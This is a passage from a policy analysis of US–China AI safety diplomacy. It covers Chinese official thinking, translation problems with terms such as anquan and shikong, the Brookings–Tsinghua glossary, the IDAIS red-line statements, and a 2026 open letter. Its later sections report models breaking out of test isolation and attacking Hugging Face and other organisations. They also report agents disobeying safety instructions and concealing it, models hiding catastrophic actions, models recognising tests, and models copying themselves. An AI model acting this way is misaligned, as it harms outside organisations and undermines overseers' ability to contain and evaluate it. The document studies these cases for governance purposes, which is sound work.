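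The party does not publish the lectures, so outsiders cannot confirm that the Politburo heard the same warning in April. The leadership had also begun to treat AI as a safety problem before Zheng spoke. In February 2025 the Politburo had discussed AI risks in a session on public security, alongside natural disasters and food safety, and a new national emergency plan had listed AI among the dangers to monitor. Zheng may have strengthened an existing concern. In July 2026, more than a year after the April summary, Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

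Zheng is also not among the CnAISDA leaders named in AI Frontiers. Singer and colleagues see the April session as a sign that the association's circle may be influencing China's leadership, but Zheng could have reached the Politburo without that circle's help.

### Access and candour

Yaqi Li questions how independently Chinese scholars can speak. The same question applies to every member of CnAISDA, since all of them are subject to state supervision, according to DigiChina. Outsiders do not know whether Chinese participants receive written instructions like those the Soviet delegates took to Pugwash.

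Triolo thinks China's safety institutions now deserve to be taken seriously, but he sees their lack of independence as a weakness. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops frontier models, receives government support and does business, and it may be asked to judge its competitors' products. He found little public evidence that it can demand to see a company's model before release, or that regulators must act on its findings. So even if foreigners agree on a test with the laboratory, Chinese companies might not be required to take it.

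This closeness to the state is also useful, because a foreign scientist who persuades Xue or Zhou is persuading someone who will soon advise a ministry or draft a standard.

How openly people speak seems to depend on the topic. Yao and Zeng have both talked publicly about human extinction, and Zeng signed the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause, so alarm about AI is evidently permitted. Criticising a named Chinese company or an official policy seems harder. CAICT's anonymous test results and Fu's defence of open models fit this pattern, though these are only two cases. People are franker in conversation. At the 2026 conference Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society like Triolo, heard that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules. Several people told him that American limits on chips leave the laboratories less computing power for testing.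 That may be true, but it also supports the case for lifting the limits.

### How far concern about loss of control has spread

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "significant shift" in Chinese discussion of AI safety over the two years to August 2024. At the 2025 World AI Conference, CnAISDA organised the event's first plenary session devoted to safety, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The change at the conference was mostly on the main stage, as Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance across the whole event, up from 15 the year before.

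In July 2026 Xi attended the conference in person for the first time, three days after Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*. In his speech he asked for "measures to forestall loss of control", according to the translation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to restrain the development of superintelligent AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that he could have written Xi's remarks on safety himself.

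Arcesati was less sure that Xi meant what foreign researchers mean by the phrase. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave another reason for caution. Chinese models now come close to the best American ones, and China wants to sell them and to lead internationally, so its leaders benefit from showing that they share the world's worries.

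Graylin left the same conference with a much more sceptical view than Triolo. People close to the regulators told him that safety, in practice, meant security and control of information. The authorities mainly wanted AI-generated content to follow state rules and avoid sensitive politics. He found that the laboratories gave little priority to weapons and almost none to loss of control, though some safety institutes were taking it up.

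Graylin and Triolo probably disagree partly because Triolo concentrated on the institutes that test models and study risk, where the change is real, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. His description of the companies fits Concordia AI's monitoring. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models Concordia tests but that safety against loss of control had stagnated.

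The official side has since changed at least its language. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. TC260, the standards committee, had already published a 90-page study of AI agents that raised some concern about people losing control of them. But the binding rules that Chinese regulators wrote in 2026 dealt with matters such as AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a complete ban on virtual partners for children. A Chinese think tank with state ties had also recently ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

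Graylin advises building proposals around criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, since he expects little interest in loss of control. That is sensible for talks with regulators but may be too cautious for talks with the scientists. Xi has now used the phrase "loss of control" himself, so a Chinese participant who wants to discuss it can quote him.

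## Agreeing on the meaning of words

When a Chinese participant quotes Xi on "loss of control," the original word is *shikong* (失控), which Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car or runaway prices. An American who hears the English phrase may picture an AI system that resists its operators. The two could sign a statement about preventing loss of control, and each could report a consensus at home, while thinking of different dangers. Kimmel argues that in official talks, an agreement carries little weight if the two countries define its terms differently.

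### Words without a settled equivalent

The hardest word is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI mostly use "safety" for harm that a system itself may cause and "security" for protection against attackers, though not consistently. Chinese speakers need extra words to make the distinction. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses only *anquan* where the English version has "AI safety and security".

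Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, urges caution. He points to a standard that Chinese regulators released in March 2025, with input from ten of the signatories. It lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. In one set of sample questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

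Singer and Colville may both be right, since a company can test for help with biological weapons and for political dissent under the same heading. A foreign participant who hears that a Chinese model has passed its *anquan* tests should therefore ask which risks the tests covered.

Nuclear specialists have partly solved the problem of distinguishing safety from security in Chinese. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *anquan* for safety and *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese writing on AI has no equally settled pair of terms.

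English usage is also changing. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. Yaqi Li, in China Focus, argues that "safety" implies a danger that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage to maximise. Chinese readers will not see the British change if translators use *anquan* for both words.

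The word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", can describe people's control over a machine or a country's control over its technology. In late 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to buy "secure and controllable" equipment. Foreign suppliers feared they would have to hand over their source code, and the regulator suspended the rules the next year. Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026. Kimmel notes that such language may be about protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

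Three other common terms cause smaller problems:

- "Red line" is *hongxian* (红线) in Chinese. Chinese officials often use it for a limit that the state imposes on those below it, such as the minimum area of farmland that the country must preserve. Western diplomats often use "red line" for a warning to an opponent. Scientists who propose red lines for AI mean something no system should be able to do or be allowed to do, and readers in the two countries may make different assumptions about who will enforce them.
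- "Alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), literally "lining up". Researchers in both countries use it for making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Chinese policy documents often have "value alignment", which leaves open whose values they mean.
- "Frontier" is *qianyan* (前沿), which can describe the leading edge of any science. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary team, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents its companies as both the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong also sees a political purpose in China's own phrase, that AI safety is a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

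### One sentence in two languages

TC260, the Chinese standards committee, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes a passage on trustworthy AI from it in both languages. The passage is one sentence in Chinese and two in English. These are its main phrases:

| Chinese | Close translation | Published English |
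|---|---|---|
| 推动形成 | promote the formation of | "We drive the establishment of" |
| 价值对齐 | value alignment | "value alignment" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe/secure, reliable, controllable | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| 严防……失控风险 | strictly guard against the risk of losing control | "strictly prevent any uncontrolled risks" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always remain under human control | "always under human control" |

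The most serious difference is in the fourth row. The Chinese refers to people losing control of AI, but "uncontrolled risks" could be any dangers that nobody is managing, including fraud or pollution. The heading of the same passage translates *shikong* as "loss of control", so an English reader would not know that both phrases translate the same word.

"Prevent" is also stronger than "guard against", because a government that promises to prevent something has failed if it happens. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy writing. The translator added "We", which makes a general policy direction read like someone's promise.

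Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes a Chinese government paper on autonomous weapons that uses the same three Chinese adjectives as the third row, but the English version reads "secure, reliable, manageable". A reader who compared only the English texts might conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety and from management to control, although the Chinese words had not changed.

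### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS set up a working group on terminology at the seventh round of their dialogue. Tsinghua CISS reported that the group first met by video on 10 August 2023 to discuss which terms to include. According to its *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. The group began with the 25 terms on both lists.

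The teams originally planned one joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By February 2024, when they discussed the first six terms in Munich, they had switched to the side-by-side comparison. Five of the six terms concerned weapons or autonomy, and the sixth was human-machine interaction. Some accounts still suggest a common text. Xu's China Daily report, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), calls the result a "shared glossary", whereas Brookings calls the lists "parallel".

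The two teams published their lists on 30 August 2024. Brookings published the American definitions in English, and CISS published the Chinese ones in separate Chinese and English editions, so readers have to open both lists to compare an entry. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms on AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added "loss of control" on 20 January 2026.

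The Americans quote government documents where they can but warn that none of their definitions is official. The Chinese working group had fourteen members, including two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology. It drew on military dictionaries, national standards and papers that China had submitted to the United Nations. The entries are therefore a fair guide to how an officer or official in each country would understand a word, even though they bind neither government.

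The entries on autonomous weapons differ most in their practical effect. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Chinese team divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, following China's 2022 paper for the United Nations. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that people cannot predict. A weapon that chose its own targets but had an off switch would be autonomous by the American definition but would seem not to be unacceptable by the Chinese one. A ban by the two governments on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" in the Chinese sense might therefore cover almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

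The Chinese entry also differs between its two language editions. The Chinese edition requires that people be able to halt an acceptable weapon at any time, while the English edition requires only that the weapon "allow human intervention".

"Meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Brookings quotes a definition by two American scholars that requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term and takes it to mean that a person confirms key steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. An operator who pressed "confirm" without understanding the target could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. The heading in the Chinese edition literally means "purposeful human control".

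The Americans define loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese author, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He proposed that control is lost when a system fails to operate according to human goals, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition could cover an ordinary malfunction. Li also includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, which Americans would normally call misuse. American and Chinese experts who agreed to work on "loss of control" could therefore arrive with quite different research plans.

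English speakers do not agree on what "loss of control" means either. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by a company that tests AI models for deception, says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term. A glossary entry also does not always match wider usage in its own language. Brookings's definition of existential risk includes permanent harm to at least 20 per cent of the world's population, while many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe.

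The American list still has no entries for safety, alignment, red line or frontier AI. Li Yaqi credits the glossary with a precise definition of "frontier model", but Brookings does not list one. The choice of terms reflects a dialogue that began with weapons. As a result, scientists writing about the dangers of advanced AI cannot borrow the definitions they need most from the list.

### Earlier glossaries

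American and Chinese nuclear scientists wrote a joint glossary of about 1,000 terms, the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008). CISAC, the arms control committee of the US National Academies, worked on it with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control after 20 years of discussions between them. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015.

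Chinese and American experts had often misunderstood each other on "deterrence". The usual Chinese translation, *weishe* (威慑), suggests intimidation. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Sciences, uses it for both dissuading an opponent from acting and forcing it to act. American strategists usually call the second "compellence". An American who says that US forces in Asia are there for deterrence may mean to reassure, but a Chinese listener may hear a threat. A dictionary that pairs the two words solves this problem only if it also explains how each side uses them.

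In 2011 the EastWest Institute, the organisation behind the anti-spam project, published twenty joint definitions of cyber terms with experts at Moscow State University. The Russians preferred to speak of "information security", which can include the political effects of what people read, while the Americans wanted to discuss networks and computers. The teams agreed to treat cyberspace as one part of a larger information space and defined terms only for that part. AI experts could similarly record that *anquan* includes political content for the Chinese side, then limit a particular text to, say, weapons and loss of control.

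Allies can agree on definitions more easily, but they still have to update them. American and European experts added 13 terms and amended 24 when they revised the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

### The name of the 2026 talks

The American and Chinese governments could not agree on a name for their talks. In June 2026, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* called the planned talks "an intergovernmental dialogue on AI", and the Chinese version of a September article by Xiao Qian used the same description. Kimmel, writing in English before the summit, called them an "AI safety dialogue". In the September announcements, Washington chose "Super Intelligence" and Beijing kept "AI".

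Neither official name contains the word "safety". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and none of the incidents that led to the talks required such a system. Trump uses the term loosely, so the White House probably did not intend a narrower agenda. But a Chinese official who took the American name literally could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a company's network was outside the dialogue's scope.

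The governments can accept two names because a title creates no obligations, and each can use the words that suit its audience at home. Diplomats sometimes leave such differences in more important texts. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan, but the verb in the Chinese text, *chengren* (承认), is closer to "recognises".

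Officials in Washington and Beijing need to know which events they must report through the channel for AI incidents. If they use different definitions, one side's silence may look like concealment. Days before the summit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Track two participants could help by testing possible definitions against past incidents.

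### How to draft in two languages

A group that wants to publish a common text or definition could work in four steps.

1. Write both versions at the same time, with at least one drafter from each side who reads both languages well. If the English is finished first, the Chinese team can only choose the nearest words to a text it can no longer change, and the same is true in reverse.

2. Test each important term on specific cases. For "loss of control", the group might consider a terrorist who gets weapons advice from a model that did exactly what he asked, a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn before its staff stop it, and an agent that escapes a test and attacks another company. Li Qiang's entry could cover all three, but the American definition clearly fits only the last. The group can then choose a narrower term or list the cases it means.

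3. Print any remaining disagreement beside the term, in both languages, with the source and date of each side's definition. A short note that the Chinese participants include political content in *anquan* is more useful than a vague definition that both sides can accept.

4. Give each version to a translator who has not seen the other, and compare the results with the originals. This would probably have caught "uncontrolled risks". It would certainly have caught a slip in the English edition of Li's entry, where extremists may learn to make weapons "Without insufficient management", the opposite of what the Chinese means. But back-translation will not reveal a disagreement over *anquan*, because "safety" and "security" both return to Chinese as the same word. The group has to find that one by discussing cases.

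## Writing a joint statement: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have met five times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to agree on a common text, publish it in English and Chinese, and sign it by name. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams could print their disagreements side by side, but the signers of a joint statement must agree on one wording, which each may have to defend at home.

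### The organisers and the signatories

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the dialogue with his research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions at an English country house. The organisers wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

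Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. Heide also co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide for conveners, which came out in the same month as the first dialogue. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal affairs as its fiscal sponsor. It became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

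The forum usually works with a local host. Its partners were the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. Its sources of funding are less clear. FAR.AI handled the early money as a sponsor, but that doesn't show where the money came from, so outsiders have less information for judging donor influence than they have for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

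IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the first statement, 24 for the second, and about 30 each for the third and fourth. Most are computer scientists, but governance experts also sign, including Xue Lan and Fu Ying from Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins. Geoffrey Hinton joined at the second meeting. A few signatories work for companies such as Zhipu, ByteDance and Anthropic, but none of the four lists includes anyone from OpenAI or Google.

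The organisers sign too, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to outside support. Four staff of the Safe AI Forum signed in Venice and three in Shanghai. Some prominent participants do not sign. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, attended but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his laboratory's researchers are.

### From discussion to signature

On the first day in Beijing, the participants discussed technical risks and possible regulation and finished with a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. According to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Soviet files on the 1960 Moscow conference are a good reason to treat such descriptions with caution.

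The Venice meeting followed the same plan. The scientists spent the first half on the text and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). A day or two is very little time to negotiate a set of prohibitions and a plan to enforce them, so somebody probably brings a draft, but it is unclear who. Who writes the draft matters because the other participants then amend that person's words instead of choosing their own.

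Presenting the text to officials so soon lets the scientists explain what they meant and learn which demands the officials think impossible. But the drafters also know who will read their work the next morning. A Chinese participant who has to present the text to a vice-minister, or an American who has to present it to a former president, will be careful about what goes in.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to Pugwash, which it credits with influence on several arms control treaties. Noema is not an independent source, because it is published by the Berggruen Institute, a partner in the dialogues. The comparison also misses a difference in method. The best evidence of Pugwash's influence is a private technical suggestion, the sealed seismic station, that reached Khrushchev within months, whereas the International Dialogues put most of their public effort into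 a signed text.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The series' website gives the date as 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Some reports have confused the two places and said the scientists met at Bletchley.

The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, carries the text, in which they conclude that AI may pose an existential risk. They asked governments to create an international process for coordinating on advanced AI and to register the most capable models. They said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety,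 and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They also wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, but did not define the red lines.

### Beijing, March 2024

The participants filled that gap at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, which the signatories called a list to build on:

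- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
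- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The enforcement plan would work through trade. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and would adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check the rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. Companies that wanted to sell abroad would therefore have a commercial reason to support strict rules at home. The burden of proof would be on developers, who would have to show by testing or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories again asked developers and government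 funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

The weakness of this plan is that the United States or China could refuse the audit and lose less than any other country would, because they have the two largest AI industries and very large markets of their own.

### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting took place at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The series' site gives the dates as 5 to 8 September, while IT-Online gives 6 to 8 September, which fits the organisers' description of a three-day event. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists and signed the joint statement.

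It addressed how to stop anyone crossing the red lines agreed in Beijing. EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the organisers' press release, summarises three demands. Governments should agree on emergency plans and on institutions to carry them out. Developers should give much fuller guarantees that advanced systems are safe. Funders should pay for more research on safety and on ways to check what developers and states claim about it.

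The full text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* connects these demands. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body would bring the authorities together and could later set standards for how they verify one another's enforcement. Countries could use market access to reward compliance and punish noncompliance. The signatories expected that states would eventually have to go further than this body.

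In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai approved of the recommendations but complained that the signatories were vague about the risks and how they would arise. In 2024, the signatories could mostly offer forecasts of those risks.

### Shanghai, July 2025

By the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants could cite experiments. They declared that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to control them, meaning that the systems could do this and tended to. They also cited examples of AI deception.

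The Shanghai signatories asked governments to make developers evaluate advanced systems before release, let experts attack the systems to find weaknesses, and monitor them after release. They wanted verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add protections later. The group then presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

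Concordia AI called the result the "Shanghai Consensus", which is easy to confuse with the Singapore Consensus, a separate document on research priorities.

### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The text of its statement appears in both languages in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua University's English account, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), counts five dialogues to date and names all four original conveners among the signatories. No sixth meeting is publicly known.

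The subject was the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very limited means would be able to mount certain kinds of cyberattack that previously only states could mount. Two months later, according to Quartz (2026), the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that capabilities like those of the leading American models would reach the public within twelve months. The forecasts were notably similar, given that one came from a group that included Chinese scientists and the other from Western intelligence agencies, but both groups were probably looking at the same models.

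On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model above the threshold would have to pass tests before release, and the developer might have to delay it. The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked developers to let verified defenders use a powerful model first, so that defenders can repair security holes before attackers find them. Developers would check the identity of other users, and governments would share information on AI-enabled attacks across borders.

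For biology, they asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, and for government testing of whether a model helps people misuse biology. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models under a system like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs.

The most delicate subject was open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and Fu Ying had publicly disagreed about them. The London signatories neither condemned nor defended such models. They noted that developers cannot take back an open model once it is released, so delaying release matters most for these models. They also asked developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Developers can take both measures and still publish the model.

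The English and Chinese versions differ in small ways, although Tsinghua calls the Chinese an official translation. The English version describes the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a mistake in converting large numbers. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, but the Chinese one defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a ministry's orders would therefore be a non-state actor only under the English definition. American prosecutors have accused China of using such companies.

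### What the texts gained and lost

| Meeting | Main danger | Main demands | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, as a possible existential risk | Registration, undefined red lines, a third of research budgets for safety | An international coordination process |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control, as a possible existential risk | Five red lines, a third of research budgets for safety | Audits as a condition of access to markets |
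| Venice, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification research | An international body, incentives and penalties |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Evaluation before release, verifiable red lines, safety by design | An international body for standards and verification |
| London, 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI | Tests and delays above a threshold, controlled access, DNA screening | A legal compact, national testing, shared information |

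The later statements are more specific about time, means and responsibility. In Beijing the signatories spoke of risks "within our lifetimes" and named no country. In London they set a one-year deadline, named the United States and China as especially responsible, and recommended measures that engineers could start on, such as rewriting old software in languages that prevent common memory errors.

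The London text does not mention existential risk, red lines, a fixed share of research spending or audits as a condition of trade. The signatories mention loss of control only as one of the wider risks ahead, and say cyberattacks should serve as a warning of those risks. They ask each leading country to test models itself and do not propose a new international body.

One explanation is the choice of subject. Terrorists threaten both governments, and Graylin advised building proposals around them for a similar reason. A group that writes about shared enemies can recommend more steps that officials might take within a year. A less generous explanation is that the signatories had failed to get red lines and settled for something easier. Both may be true, and we can't tell from the published texts.

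During a test three months after the London meeting, a company's own models carried out the most alarming AI cyberattack so far, with no terrorist involved. The London proposals for controlled access and delayed release would have done little to stop it, because the models had not yet been released.

### Whether anyone can measure the red lines

The World Economic Forum (2025), which cited the Beijing statement, distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. Testers measure harmful use by comparing what people can do with and without the AI system. To measure harmful behaviour, they test whether a system can do something harmful and whether it does so unasked.

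Under the Beijing red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, no system should "be able to" do these things, so a system could cross those lines without ever misbehaving. A system crosses the power-seeking line only if it acts. This difference greatly affects how many lines current systems have crossed.

**Cyberattacks.** The evidence on this line changed fastest. In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report found no reports of a fully autonomous end-to-end attack, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In mid-July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026).

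The models could clearly attack outside systems without a person directing them. It is less clear whether they caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", as the line requires. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, calls the incidents so far relatively minor. The harm clause is a flaw, because regulators could not be sure that a system had crossed the line until after the damage. Testers can avoid this problem by running attacks on a simulated company network and estimating what the damage would have been.

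Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts that current systems pose an existential threat, regards these incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may be right about the cause, but if a badly built test environment let a model attack another company, the model was still capable of the attack and carried it out.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models had created separate running copies of themselves, Meta's in five out of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. Xudong Pan, one of the researchers, signed the Shanghai statement the following year. The researchers had given the models suitable software and told them to make copies, so the trials show ability under favourable conditions. A system that copied itself without permission would also have to find a computer to run on and avoid detection.

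Improvement is harder to judge. AI companies use their models to write code for later models, and engineers approve the work. The line requires human "approval and assistance", but an engineer who approves thousands of changes after barely reading them arguably meets the requirement. Testers could count the steps that a system completes without help, but nobody has agreed on a limit.

Testers can measure the red line on weapons better than the others. They give one group internet access and another group internet access plus an AI system, then compare how well each does. The London signatories concluded from such studies that AI gives substantial help in writing instructions for laboratory work with viruses. By mid-2025 it could also help non-experts with some steps in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools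 could be misused.

Current systems are therefore close to this line in biology, and on a strict reading may have crossed it. This is uncertain because the text gives no number for "substantially", and because the signatories wrote "design", whereas much of the evidence concerns instructions and laboratory work. The virus studies cannot show whether these systems help people who want nuclear weapons.

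**Power seeking.** The word "unduly" makes this line almost impossible to test as written. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes the Hugging Face attack as AI commandeering resources. A sceptic could reply that the agents took whatever helped them finish a task, not to gain influence. To test whether a system crosses the line, developers would have to list in advance the accounts, money and computing power it may use, then record every attempt to get more.

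**Deception.** In simulations that Yao's institutes published in 2025, many models hid a catastrophic action that they had chosen themselves. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reported that a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio concluded after the Hugging Face attack that AI agents had knowingly disobeyed safety instructions and concealed it. These cases show deception, but a system crosses this line only if it "consistently" misleads people about the other four lines, which nobody has shown yet.

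However, success would be hard to see. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio's 2026 safety report found that models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. Deception therefore weakens the evidence on every other red line, and a negotiator should probably treat it as the most important of the five, although testers can measure it least reliably.

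Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing text, thinks the red lines should bind people too. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposes a rule against giving up meaningful and sufficient human control. Such a rule would cover a company that ran dangerous tests with poor safeguards. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, similarly blamed the Hugging Face attack on the company's management. Inspectors can check a manager's actions more easily than a model's intentions.

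### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and several hundred other researchers published an open letter about these incidents. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted it, according to a Russian report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The signatories made three demands:

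- Developers should immediately adopt much stronger containment for models capable of cyberattacks. At first they should "air gap" these models, that is, cut them off from every outside network.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access, and to keep track of containment failures.
- Developers should report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

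Reports give different numbers of signatures, probably because researchers kept adding their names. Relying on Australia's ABC, UA.News reports 350 signatories from 31 countries in *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, while dpa-AFX reports 463 from 34.

The letter had some clear advantages over a negotiated statement. Its organisers published it three months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the dialogues have met every four to ten months and must plan far ahead. The organisers could also focus on one failure. Walsh thinks that cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the attack, and compares the proposed body to the independent investigators who examine aviation accidents. No statement from the dialogues contains a remedy so closely tied to an event.

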